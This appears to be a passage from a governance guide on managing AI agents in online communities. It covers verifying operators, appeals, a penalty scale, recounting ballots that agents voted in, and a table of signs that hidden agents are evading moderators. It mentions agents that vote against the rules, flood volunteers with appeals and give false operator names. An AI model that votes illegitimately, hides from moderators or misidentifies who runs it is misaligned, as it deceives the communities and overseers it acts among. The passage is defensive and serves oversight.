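Moderators can sometimes act without deciding whether an account is run by a human. One Wikipedia editor argued that an agent and a person pretending to be one call for the same response. This is right for an account that files 300 worthless bug reports, but not for a vote, because a real member is entitled to vote. A member accused of being an agent should be able to settle the matter by meeting two established members or explaining their work in a live conversation.

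People can also use accusations to influence a vote, since suspending a few voters can reverse a close result. The community should set disputed votes aside instead of cancelling them. If those votes could change the result, the community should resolve the disputes before announcing it. Someone other than the accusers should decide whether an accusation is valid.

### Appeals and penalties

An agent can keep writing complaints and appeals for as long as someone pays for computing, and volunteers have to read them. A community can require the human member who registered the agent to bring any appeal, limit appeals to one per decision, and have them heard by people who weren't involved in that decision. A person wrongly blocked as an undeclared agent has no registered member to appeal for them, so they need an address outside the forum where a human will answer.

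Moderators can't rely on an agent to identify who runs it, since it may give the wrong name, whether by mistake or maliciously. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run the matplotlib agent to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys show that the person controls the account, although someone else may control it too. The community shouldn't publish the name of a supposed operator until the claim passes such a check.

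Penalties shouldn't depend on whether the operator ordered the misconduct. Both operators in these cases left their agents largely unsupervised, and a rule that punished only explicit orders would reward people for not looking. The example community could use a scale like this:

| What the operator did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Failed to register an agent that did no harm | Register it and lose any points it earned |
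| Didn't stop an agent within 24 hours of a request | No agents for a year |
| Let an agent vote against the rules | No vote for a year |
| Ran false accounts to win a ballot | Expulsion and loss of any deposit |

A 24-hour deadline is much easier to apply than a test of intent. The penalty for hiding an agent must also be clearly harsher than the penalty for a registered agent's mistake, or operators will have a reason not to register. Neither the deadline nor the penalties can be enforced against an operator who isn't a member. In that case, the community can only close the account and undo the agent's actions.

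### Votes already cast

Suppose a grant passes by 121 votes to 90, and investigators later find that 40 of the voters were agents. If the ballot was public, they can subtract those votes. If 35 were in favour and five against, the grant still passes, 86 to 85.

In a secret ballot nobody knows how the 40 voted. If *b* is the number of invalid votes and *m* is the winning margin, the result is safe only when:

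b < m

The winning side then stays ahead even if it received every invalid vote. Here *b* is 40 and *m* is 31, so the members should vote again. The test assumes investigators have found all the invalid votes, so a result that passes narrowly still deserves some suspicion.

The losing side always has a reason to allege fraud. A community can limit such claims by reopening a decision only if a challenger identifies at least as many suspect votes as the winning margin, and does so within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Large payments should wait until that period ends, and so should changes to the voting rules, because an operator could otherwise use a captured ballot to abolish the right to challenge it.

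Elections are harder to undo because other people will have relied on what the winner did in office. The members could hold a new election, let routine decisions stand, and vote again on anything that gave money or rights to the winner's supporters.

### Signs that the rule is failing

| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations jump before a valuable ballot | An operator is adding accounts | The ballot attracted publicity |
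| Many votes arrive within seconds of each other | One script controls them | Everyone received the same reminder |
| Voting-bloc entropy falls | Someone is buying or coordinating votes | Recent proposals were uncontroversial, or fewer people voted |
| Turnout rises but forum discussion doesn't | Agents or paid members are voting | Voting became easier |
| Two accounts regularly accept each other's work | One operator runs both | They are the only experts on that subject |
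| Operators stop registering agents | They are hiding them | The agents weren't useful |
| Moderators never catch anyone | They can't detect agents | Nobody is breaking the rule |

Any of these signs is a reason to repeat the audit with current prices. For the last one, the community can also test its moderators, provided members have agreed in advance to unannounced tests. Suppose organisers plant ten agent accounts whose votes don't count, and the moderators find six. If the moderators also find 12 real agents in the same period, they are probably catching about 60% of the real agents. That would mean there are about 20, with eight still hidden. There would be more if real operators hide their agents better than the organisers did.
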